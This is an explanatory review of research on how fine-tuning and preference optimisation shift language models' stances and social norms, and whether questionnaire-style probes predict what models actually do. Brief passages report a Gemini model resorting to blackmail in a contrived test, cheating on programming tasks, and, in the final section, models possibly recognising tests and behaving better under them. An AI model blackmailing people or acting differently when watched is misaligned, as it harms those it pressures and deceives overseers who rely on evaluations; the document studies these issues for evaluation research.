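An experiment that compares two training algorithms and two datasets needs all four combinations, because the effect of the algorithm may depend on the dataset. Suppose that after training on dataset A, a model condemns the passenger in 55% of its answers with PPO and 60% with DPO, while after training on dataset B it does so in 55% with PPO and 85% with DPO. A researcher who used only dataset A would see a difference of 5 points and conclude that the choice of algorithm hardly matters, although the difference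 on dataset B is 30 points.

Training results also vary by chance, because the order of the examples is random. Two runs with the same method and data can produce very different results, as happened with RoBERTa-base in the Moral Bias Probe experiments. A difference between the results of two algorithms is weak evidence until the researcher has repeated each run and found that it exceeds this variation.

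### How Value Drifts measures change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind on political and social opinions. They fine-tuned each of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains task instructions and answers that a language model wrote. They then trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO.

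The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and family. One asks, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$. The *drift magnitude* between two checkpoints is

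$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

If support for immigration starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.55, its drift magnitude is +0.25. The magnitudes for the three stances add up to zero because any gain for one comes from the others.

The *drift time* is the fraction of training steps a stance takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. For example, if support peaks at 0.60, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.64, and first reaches 0.57 after 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.3. A low drift time is not very informative when a stance barely moves, because almost any checkpoint is then close to the peak.

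### What the fine-tuning data changed

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run had about 6,000 steps and a checkpoint every 500, so that drift time corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint, and the change may have come sooner. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15.

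These shifts resemble the stances in the datasets. Bhatia and colleagues picked the examples most similar to their test questions and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators meant to teach opinions about immigration. However, WildChat has more than five times as many training examples, and the models made three passes through each dataset, so the WildChat models also trained for far longer. Training on samples of equal size would show how much of the larger shift comes from the content.

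The term "neutral" also needs careful interpretation. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and only 38% discussed both sides. A model that learned from them may have become more inclined to decline the question rather than to give a balanced view.

The starting point is also hard to measure. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice questions. Each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not score these answers as opinions. A plain-text format that suits base models can also distort results for chatbots. Reblitz-Richardson found that, with no incentive present, OLMo 3 leaned toward violations more as an actor than as a judge in its chat format, but less in plain text.

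Bhatia and colleagues asked for free text and added the word "Response:" for base models, but some of the measured drift may still come from the models learning to answer at all. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions of the same base model avoids this problem because their shared starting value cancels out. On immigration, Llama 3 3B was 0.37 more neutral after fine-tuning on WildChat than after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

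### What PPO, DPO and SimPO optimise

Let $x$ be a prompt, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the current model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer that the language model has just written. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.

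For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the frozen copy.

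In place of the comparison with the frozen copy, SimPO uses each answer's log probability divided by its length $|y|$, and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

A simple case shows what $\beta$ does in DPO. Suppose annotators repeatedly compare an answer that condemns the seated passenger with one that excuses him, and a share $p$ of them prefer the condemning answer. If training reaches the minimum of the loss, the odds of the condemning answer against the excusing one become

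$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, the odds rise by a factor of about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2.25 when $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point, as it does in PPO.

Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO's $\beta$ in this way, but write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, and report an experiment that they take to confirm this. Their claim about DPO contradicts the usual meaning of $\beta$ and the DPO formula they print. In a short run, a smaller $\beta$ could reduce drift because it also scales down each update, but the optimisers that developers normally use largely cancel this scaling.

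The confusion may come from notation. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies the penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker penalty. A study of encoded norms should give the formula alongside its value of $\beta$.

### Ordinary preference data and data with opposing stances

Bhatia and colleagues first used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that preference optimisation caused little or no drift. They attribute this to the similarity of the preferred and rejected answers, which in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed in things like length and tone. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing a model's stance.

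The explanation is sensible, but "minimal" understates some of the results. SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, while fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by only 0.15.

To test the explanation, they had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. In one version of the dataset, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other, the labels were swapped. The table shows the appendix's drift magnitudes for the preferred stance, averaged over all 11 topics.

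| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca (model unclear) | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca (model unclear) | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

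It is unclear which model the last two rows describe, because the appendix gives the same drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in all 198 entries, to two decimal places. Two different models would not produce identical results, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

The contrasting answers clearly allowed preference optimisation to move stances a long way. But the similarity of answers in ordinary pairs may not have been the only obstacle, because most of those pairs also concern other topics, while every prompt in the new dataset is on a tested topic. A better control would use the same prompts with two answers that share a stance and differ only in style.

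### Why the algorithms moved stances by different amounts

The main text of Bhatia and colleagues' paper doesn't match its appendix on the effect of DPO. For Llama 3 3B trained to prefer opposition to immigration, the main text gives a drift of 0.46 in *support*, but in the appendix 0.46 is the rise in opposition, and support fell by 0.06.

They also describe DPO as moving only partway toward a stance that fine-tuning had made unlikely. That description fits Qwen 3 4B, which moved further toward support than toward opposition on nine of the 11 topics, but not Llama 3 3B, which moved further toward opposition on six. On abortion, Llama's opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more.

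They explain the partial shifts by saying that a model trained with DPO learns most from preferred answers that were already likely. However, at the start of training the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss gives every pair the same weight. When the preferred answers always take the same stance, $p$ in the formula above is 1 and the ideal odds are infinite for any $\beta$. A partial shift therefore suggests that training stopped early or that what the model learned didn't fully generalize to the test questions.

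PPO preserved stances after WildChat but not after Alpaca, where it moved models toward opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The penalty for diverging from the starting model can't explain this difference if its strength was the same in both cases. A more likely reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. It therefore has few opposing answers to reward when the model almost always declines to take a side, and more when the model often takes one. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar cause for weak effects of GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards the better ones relative to the rest.

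Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest drift to its margin, because the training signal weakens once the preferred answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But changing the margin made little difference, which is surprising if the margin limits the drift.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap between the algorithms is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was $10^{-5}$ for DPO, 20 times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ used for PPO and SimPO. The experiment therefore mostly compares combinations of algorithm and training settings, not the algorithms alone. Equal learning rates wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because the three losses have different scales. It would be better to try several rates with each algorithm and compare models that fit the preference data equally well.

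### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Liu and colleagues come closest to a replication. They used opinion-poll questions on which two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0% to 100% of the examples. They trained three base models with five sequences of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. They repeated all five sequences with two more random seeds, while Bhatia and colleagues mention no repeated runs.

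One experiment tested whether later training could undo an opinion, using 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties when 40–60% of the new examples were Democratic. DPO on a balanced set left the versions close to their starting positions. It brought an extreme version back to the middle only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other party.

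This difference follows from the objectives. Fine-tuning on a set that is half Republican and half Democratic pulls the odds toward 1 to 1 from any starting point. In DPO, a balanced set means $p = 0.5$, so the formula leaves the old odds unchanged. If the old odds are 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 61% of the comparisons must favour the other side to make the odds even. So the first fine-tuning lasts partly because preference optimisation adjusts the model's existing odds, whereas another round of fine-tuning can replace them.

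Dierking and colleagues tested choices closer to social norms, such as everyday decisions at work or in the family that set individual freedom against group obligations. They trained each model toward one side. The model's default answers moved to that side under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reward-based training, even in the two areas of life they had left out of the training data. They ran DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and reward-based training only on Llama 3.1, so their results don't show how those two methods compare.

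The models also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, and at recognising which answer expressed that side's view. Extra training on recognition questions restored much of the ability to answer from the other side and mostly preserved the new default. Researchers should therefore ask the model two questions at each checkpoint, one about its own verdict and one about the verdict it expects from a named group. Otherwise they could see the model's verdict on the seated passenger change and miss that it can no longer predict what people in another town think of him.

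Reblitz-Richardson's results for successive stages of OLMo 3 also suggest that much of the model's response to incentives is in place early. The effect of an incentive was already 1.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. DPO did not increase it, and the final reinforcement learning added at most a few tenths of a point. However, DPO did make the model slightly more inclined to choose the violating option when it had no incentive to do so, as it did in Ai2's Tulu 3.

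### From political stances to social norms

These results don't directly show how training changes everyday norms. *Value Drifts* measures a model's stances, not what a group expects, and someone can oppose immigration without believing that its supporters break a shared rule. The size of the drift also varied by topic. In Llama 3 3B, DPO moved stances on abortion by 0.84 and 0.90, but moved stances on family and relationships, which are closer to norms, by only about 0.20 in either direction.

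Norms that nearly everyone accepts may be harder to change through training than political opinions, because the base model has seen so much text that agrees with them. But the Moral Bias Probe found that training on a seemingly unrelated task could lower agreement with such norms. Resolving this requires repeating the design with both widely accepted and contested norms. Each norm needs several wordings and a reverse-keyed version, since training can change a model's response bias as well as its verdicts.

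The stance labels may also have been wrong on some topics. When the preferred answers opposed racism, DPO raised the share of Llama's answers labelled as supporting it by 0.18. It seems more likely that GPT-4o sometimes labelled support for fighting racism as "support" than that DPO made Llama more supportive of racism. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's labels in a check on 25,000 answers, but both models may have made the same mistake on this topic.

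The models in *Value Drifts* have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the follow-up experiments used models of similar size. Larger models may respond differently to the same training.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 report on much larger models, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual data, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two groups scored much alike on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks.

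The team calls the work informal and warns against generalizing the results to other model families or future versions of Gemini. They also didn't test social norms. Still, the work is the best available evidence that fine-tuning can determine much of how a commercial model behaves.

Reinforcement learning can still matter when a behavior comes from fine-tuning, because the example answers often come from another model that has already been through it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and varied only the source of the answers. The model kept two of Gemini's behaviors when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on OLMo's original answers. These were doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. A third behavior, expressing distress when repeatedly told that it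 was wrong, depended more on the prompts.

This design separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers, which are usually both called "training data", and it would work well for norms. A researcher could keep the prompts the same, take the answers from two models that disagree about the seated passenger, and see which verdict the trained model gives.

The follow-up also shows why deleting suspicious examples is a poor test of where a norm came from. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on the prompts that involved dates, about 7% of the total, removed the confusion about the year, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models on another model's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and word-reference questions. The small models picked up that model's political, educational and religious leanings,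 although none of the questions called for an opinion. A developer who searches the fine-tuning data for statements about bus seats could therefore miss most of what shaped the verdict.

Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models because they have no access to the base models, the data or the intermediate checkpoints. They can run the same probe on successive releases to see whether verdicts changed. They can also train some closed models further, as Dierking and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 mini, to see how the finished model responds to new data. Neither method shows why verdicts changed between releases or how a model acquired its present ones. A developer could provide much of the missing evidence without releasing any weights by running a public norm probe after each training stage and publishing the scores.

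## Whether stated norms predict what a model does

If a developer published norm scores after each training stage, people would read them as a forecast of the advice, letters and bookings the finished chatbot will produce. According to *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), the general assumption behind such tests is that a bias in a model's answers also affects real applications.

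The assumption combines two inferences. The first is that if the model calls the seated passenger rude, something stable in it must match the norm of giving up seats to elderly people. The second is that if the model encodes this norm, a travel assistant built on it will help elderly travellers get seats.

Sensitivity to wording weakens the first inference. The second can fail even when the model gives the same verdict under every wording, because judging a passenger and booking a seat are different tasks with different prompts, and training may have shaped the model's responses to them separately.

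### Convergent, discriminant and ecological validity

Psychologists ask several questions to judge whether a test measures what it should. One is whether it has *convergent validity*, meaning that its scores correlate with those of other tests that should be related. For example, models that are strict about giving up seats should also tend to be strict about holding doors for people with heavy bags, if both reflect consideration for strangers.

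A probe has *discriminant validity* if its scores correlate only weakly with measures of things that should be unrelated. Strictness about bus seats, for example, should barely predict strictness about wearing black at funerals. If the two correlate as strongly as two sets of questions about bus seats do, the probe is probably measuring general severity or a response bias. The same bias can produce a correlation that looks like convergent validity, so researchers need to check for both kinds of validity.

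*Ecological validity* is how well a probe's scores match what the model does in the kind of task people use it for. A probe of the seat norm has ecological validity if the models that condemn the passenger most firmly also do the most to find seats for elderly travellers.

### General attitudes and specific acts

Social psychologists have long known that people's general attitudes predict specific acts poorly, and that an attitude predicts an act best when both are equally specific. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) applies this *correspondence principle* to language models, using hair discrimination as an example. Similarly, the question "Should people respect the elderly?" is too general to be a good predictor of whether someone will offer a particular elderly woman a seat on a bus at rush hour. A question about offering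 a seat at rush hour would probably predict this better.

Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework for choosing probes and predicting which results will carry over to real use. They treat ecological validity as a match between a specific probe and a specific task, so a probe can be valid for one application but not another.

The principle also implies that a general attitude should predict many acts together better than it predicts any one of them. Suppose the attitude correlates at $r$ with each single act, and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with each other. Its correlation with the average of $k$ acts is then

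$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

If a probe has a correlation of $r = 0.2$ with each act, and the acts have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ with one another, the probe's correlation with the average of 20 acts is 0.53. A probe that fails to predict behavior on one task may therefore still help predict a model's general conduct, but a researcher has to observe many different tasks to find out.

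### Seventeen models and three questionnaires

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the second inference directly. They gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, some hostile to women and others patronising, such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men." The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions, including one on whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Each model answered the items one at a time, in five runs.

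To check reliability, Jung and colleagues reworded the questionnaire items, reversed the order of the answer options, and ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". GPT-5 wrote the new wordings, and two researchers corrected them. Because even careful rewording can shift the meaning slightly, the team recruited 150 people in the United States to answer both versions, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks.

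Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as people were. But the standard was lenient, because a model passed unless its consistency would have made it an outlier among the participants. Gemma 3 12B passed on the moral questionnaire even though it gave the same answer to both versions of an item only 41% of the time.

Changing the final punctuation mark had little effect on most models' answers, but reversing the options had a large effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B's answers never changed with the punctuation and always changed when the options were reversed. A model that always picked the same position, regardless of the question, would behave this way.

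The correlations between questionnaires had the expected signs. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47), and those that endorsed authority more tended to score higher on patronising sexism (0.43). Those that endorsed fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). These correlations are weak evidence of convergent validity, though Jung and colleagues take them to confirm it. With 17 unrelated models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 for a conventional two-sided test to distinguish it from zero, and these 17 come from only a few families.

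### Reference letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues then paired each questionnaire with a task that people might give a chatbot. They excluded one model, Centaur, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough. The last column gives the range of scores for the other 16.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the score measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far gender-stereotyped words differ between the letters (1 = no difference) | 1.42 to 1.75 |
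| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are (0 = no difference) | 0.01 to 3.21 |
| Morality | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that sides with each moral foundation | 0.23 to 0.34 for authority, 0.59 to 0.71 for fairness |

If the questionnaires had ecological validity, models that scored high on them would also score high on the matching tasks. Jung and colleagues report weak to strong negative correlations for sexism and racism, so the models that made the most biased recommendations tended to look the least biased on the questionnaires. For the five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

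Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but highest on the letters. One letter for a woman praised her "warm and generous spirit", the kind of phrase that research on hiring associates with worse outcomes for women.

These correlations show only whether a questionnaire ranks models correctly. A developer may care more about whether a single model's answers describe how it behaves, and the task scores are worrying in that respect too. Fifteen of the 16 models clearly recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users, while the score for the other model, Gemma 3 1B, was indistinguishable from zero.

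### Whether the tasks and questionnaires measured the same thing

One defense of the questionnaires is that they failed to predict results on the tasks because the tasks measured something else. The details of the tasks strongly support this defense.

The letters were scored with lists of words. For a stereotypically female category such as warmth, let $w_f$ and $w_m$ be the numbers of listed words in the letters for women and men, and $t_f$ and $t_m$ the total numbers of words. The score for the category is

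$$\text{OR} = \frac{w_f/(t_f - w_f)}{w_m/(t_m - w_m)},$$

and the final score is the average over five categories. The printed list for warmth contains "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose two letters of 300 words praise a woman and a man in identical terms. Each uses a possessive pronoun ten times, an object pronoun twice and ten other words on the list. The woman's letter then has 22 listed words and the man's has 12, which gives a ratio of 1.90. Even if the other four categories show no difference at all, the final score is 1.18. If the program counted the list as printed, English grammar accounts for part of every model's sexism score, and a model that uses more pronouns looks more sexist.

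The advice task has a different problem. In one dilemma, a family dog with a peaceful history has bitten a child, and the owner must decide whether to put it down. Advice to spare the dog counts against care, but one of the questionnaire's care items states that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. A model that agreed strongly with this item and advised accordingly would score high for care on the questionnaire and low on the task.

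The scores for advice also varied little between models, and noise weakens correlations. If two measures have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the observed correlation is about $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ times the true one. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would look like 0.3.

Differences in capability might explain a strong negative correlation, which noise can't. Jung and colleagues observe that larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire but worse on the housing task. From smallest to largest, the four Qwen 2.5 models scored 0.86, 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 on the housing task. A model can steer Black users toward poorer neighbourhoods only if it has some information about which neighbourhoods are poor and who lives there. A small model without this information picks more or less at random, so its choices look fair. If larger models are also better at identifying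 racist statements they should reject, size alone could produce the negative correlation. Researchers could check this by asking each model which neighbourhoods are better off, then comparing models that answer about equally well.

The reply therefore weakens the claim that models act against their stated attitudes. The questionnaires are still poor predictors of behaviour, because a company that relied on them to choose a model for housing advice would have chosen badly. Jung and colleagues also point out that, among people, scores on such questionnaires are linked to behaviour.

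For social norms, a fairer test would compare a model's verdicts and actions in the same situations. A researcher could ask a model for its verdict on each of the 16 bus situations, then have it assign seats in those situations as a booking agent. Because the comparison would be within one model, differences in capability between models couldn't distort it. The researcher would need to check whether the model's actions match its verdicts in each situation, as well as how often it follows the norm. Suppose it excuses the seated passenger in four of the situations, for instance because he looks ill, but as an agent makes him stand in all 16. It has followed the norm every time, but its verdicts didn't predict its actions in those four situations.

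### Imitation, many considerations and several viewpoints

A model whose verdicts match its actions on a list of situations may still contradict its verdicts in situations outside the list. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral *performance*, producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They argue that researchers need to assess competence to predict how a model will behave in future. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, quotes their view that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale.

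One of the three difficulties the roadmap deals with is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Its training data may contain thousands of complaints about young people who stay seated while an old person stands, and the model may produce the usual condemnation whenever a story resembles them. A researcher could test this with a story that only looks familiar, such as one in which the elderly woman is a ticket inspector doing her rounds. If the model still condemns the passengers for not offering her a seat, it is probably responding to the resemblance.

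A second difficulty is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some moral and some not, whose relevance changes with context. The right verdict on the passenger may depend on his health, the woman's age, the length of the journey and how hard the driver brakes. We can't tell from one correct verdict which of these affected the model's answer.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that test items are often easier than real situations. Most items present a ready-made scenario that highlights the morally relevant facts, and few test whether a model notices that it needs more information. A real user who asks "Was I rude?" may not mention that he had twisted his ankle. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues therefore assess whether a model identifies the relevant features, weights them, gives reasons for them, reaches a coherent judgment and recognises missing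 information.

The third difficulty is moral pluralism. People all over the world use the same model, so Haas and colleagues argue that it should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. If two towns have conflicting norms, a model that advises visitors to each should give opposite verdicts. A researcher who counted this as inconsistency would penalise correct answers, so researchers should expect consistency only among verdicts about the same town.

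Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests that try to break an apparent competence with tests that try to confirm it. This is a plan for research and doesn't show whether any particular model is competent. Imitation may also be good enough for many purposes. If a booking assistant handles only a few hundred kinds of request, a company can test them all and doesn't need to know why the answers are right. Imitation is less likely to be enough when users bring situations that nobody tested, which is common with a general chatbot.

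### Whether models can rank moral violations

If a model weighs moral considerations against each other, its choices should be *transitive*. For example, if it rates shoving a passenger as worse than insulting one, and insulting one as worse than keeping a seat, it should also rate shoving as worse than keeping a seat. If it doesn't, no set of wrongness scores for the three acts can match its choices.

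Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. They used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to say which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, making 60 sets across the five models. They read the probability of each choice from the first token.

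Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the model calls a violation of $x$ worse than one of $y$. The weakest test asks whether a single ranking exists in which $P_{xy} \geq 0.5$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$. The strict test raises the threshold to 0.9. A third test allows the model to draw on several rankings at random, as long as each is transitive. This one is relevant to pluralism, because it accepts a model that mixes the priorities of different people. Among other things, it requires for any three principles that

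$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weakest test, 8 passed the strict one and 13 passed the third. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the weakest test and 6 passing the strict one.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the structure is partial and unstable, though it is still far from random. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but the 21 two-way choices between them can turn out in about 2.1 million ways. If every preference were a coin toss, only about one set of choices in 400 would fit a ranking and so pass the weakest test, whereas 60% of the models' sets did.

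However, passing doesn't show that a model responded to the moral content. A model that always called the longer sentence worse would produce a perfect ranking. One of Grok's results came close to this. At the fourth level of severity, its choices passed the weakest test in both presentation orders, but the two rankings disagreed on 18 of the 21 pairs. Its choices in those 18 pairs depended on which violation came first, so order determined most of a ranking that looked coherent.

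Across all models, changing the order led to a different ranking or a different failure in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure makes the instability look somewhat worse than it is, because even swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a different ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the weakest test and the third test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this apparent shared moral hierarchy an artefact of averaging, because for most of these models the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

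| | $P_{AB}$ | $P_{BC}$ | $P_{AC}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, but C over A |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, A over C, but C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A over B over C |

Averaging the two sets produces a ranking that neither has on its own. Averaging over the two presentation orders can be justified because it cancels any preference for one position. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to justify, because a model may reasonably rank mild violations differently from severe ones. It would be useful to average only the two orders at each severity level and then repeat the tests.

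Even a stable ranking might not be a ranking of principles. At every level of severity, people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty. A model that responded only to severity would therefore also put physical care first and loyalty last.

Intransitive choices count against the claim that a model weighs its norms on a single scale. The model may still hold those norms, since it can reliably condemn both shoving and refusing to give up a seat but be inconsistent about which is worse. This inconsistency may not matter for most everyday questions, which involve only one norm, but it matters a great deal when an agent has to break one norm to keep another.

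### Agents whose choices depend on the wording

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of decisions in three simulations. In the first, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak. In the second, the model can recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can tell a bank's customer how the bank uses personal data, although its instructions favour sending a link.

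Each simulation had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. The researchers ran each combination 100 times and asked whether the choices formed a coherent policy, without saying which action was right. A paraphrase shouldn't change how often the model enters the code. As the stakes rise, the model may switch from one action to the other once, but it shouldn't switch back. Its choices also shouldn't be close to random.

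A fourth requirement covered versions where everyone involved wanted the same action and the relevant authority allowed it. A model failed if it still chose the other action.

None of the nine models met these standards in all three simulations, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. A paraphrase alone changed how often one model took an action by 99 percentage points, but that was the largest shift in 135 comparisons (nine models, three simulations and five levels), so typical shifts may be much smaller. The simulations were also dilemmas with two defensible options, where models are most likely to be inconsistent.

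These results limit how well any probe of stated norms can predict what a model does. If an agent stops the leak under one wording of its instructions and lets it continue under another, no single verdict can predict both. A researcher who finds a mismatch between verdict and action may then blame the model's insincerity when the cause is the wording of the action task. Researchers therefore need to test both verdicts and actions with several wordings. The agent's settings also affect what it does. In a separate check, Libert and colleagues found that changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved the rate of violations by up to 48 points.

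Studies that directly compare models' statements with their choices mostly find a gap, but also some agreement. Jung and colleagues cite four papers from 2025, including *The Personality Illusion* and *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, that report a mismatch between what models say about themselves and what they do. Wasson and colleagues cite another finding that the values models report don't predict their later judgments. In *GYROval*, however, models' rankings as judges, advisers and agents partly agreed. The prompt format can also reverse the direction of the gap, as it did for OLMo 3 in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments.

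### When a model recognises a test

The questionnaire format may also affect a model's answers. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics, such as whether women are too easily offended, may trigger safeguards learned in training that a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain why some models score low on sexism but write letters that contain stereotypes.

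Three mechanisms could produce this pattern. The model may have memorised the published item and the answer people approve of. It may respond cautiously to any question about a sensitive topic. Or it may have learned to distinguish tests from ordinary requests and to behave better in tests. The last would be the most serious for anyone who relies on test results, because good answers in tests would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

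Jung and colleagues didn't try to separate these mechanisms. Their reworded items would not have been in the training data, which reduces memorisation. But they report how often answers changed, which doesn't show whether the models looked more sexist on the new items than on the familiar ones.

To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher could test the seat norm in four ways: as a well-known published item, as a newly written item, as a question from a passenger asking for advice, and as a booking decision in which nobody mentions manners. If the verdict changes between the first two, memorisation is likely. If it changes between the new item and the passenger's question, the exam-like format may be responsible. A change at the booking decision is harder to interpret, because the question is less obvious and the model is also acting.

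The effect of a model recognising that it is being tested is easier to isolate if the task stays the same and only its surroundings change. One version of the booking task might use placeholder names and a single obvious moral choice, while another has realistic customer records, routine requests and the same choice partway through. Researchers should first confirm that the choice is equivalent in both. Using a task instead of a questionnaire doesn't guarantee that the model won't recognise the test. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations, which lead to one decision after a scripted history, are not fully realistic, so a model could recognise them as tests too.

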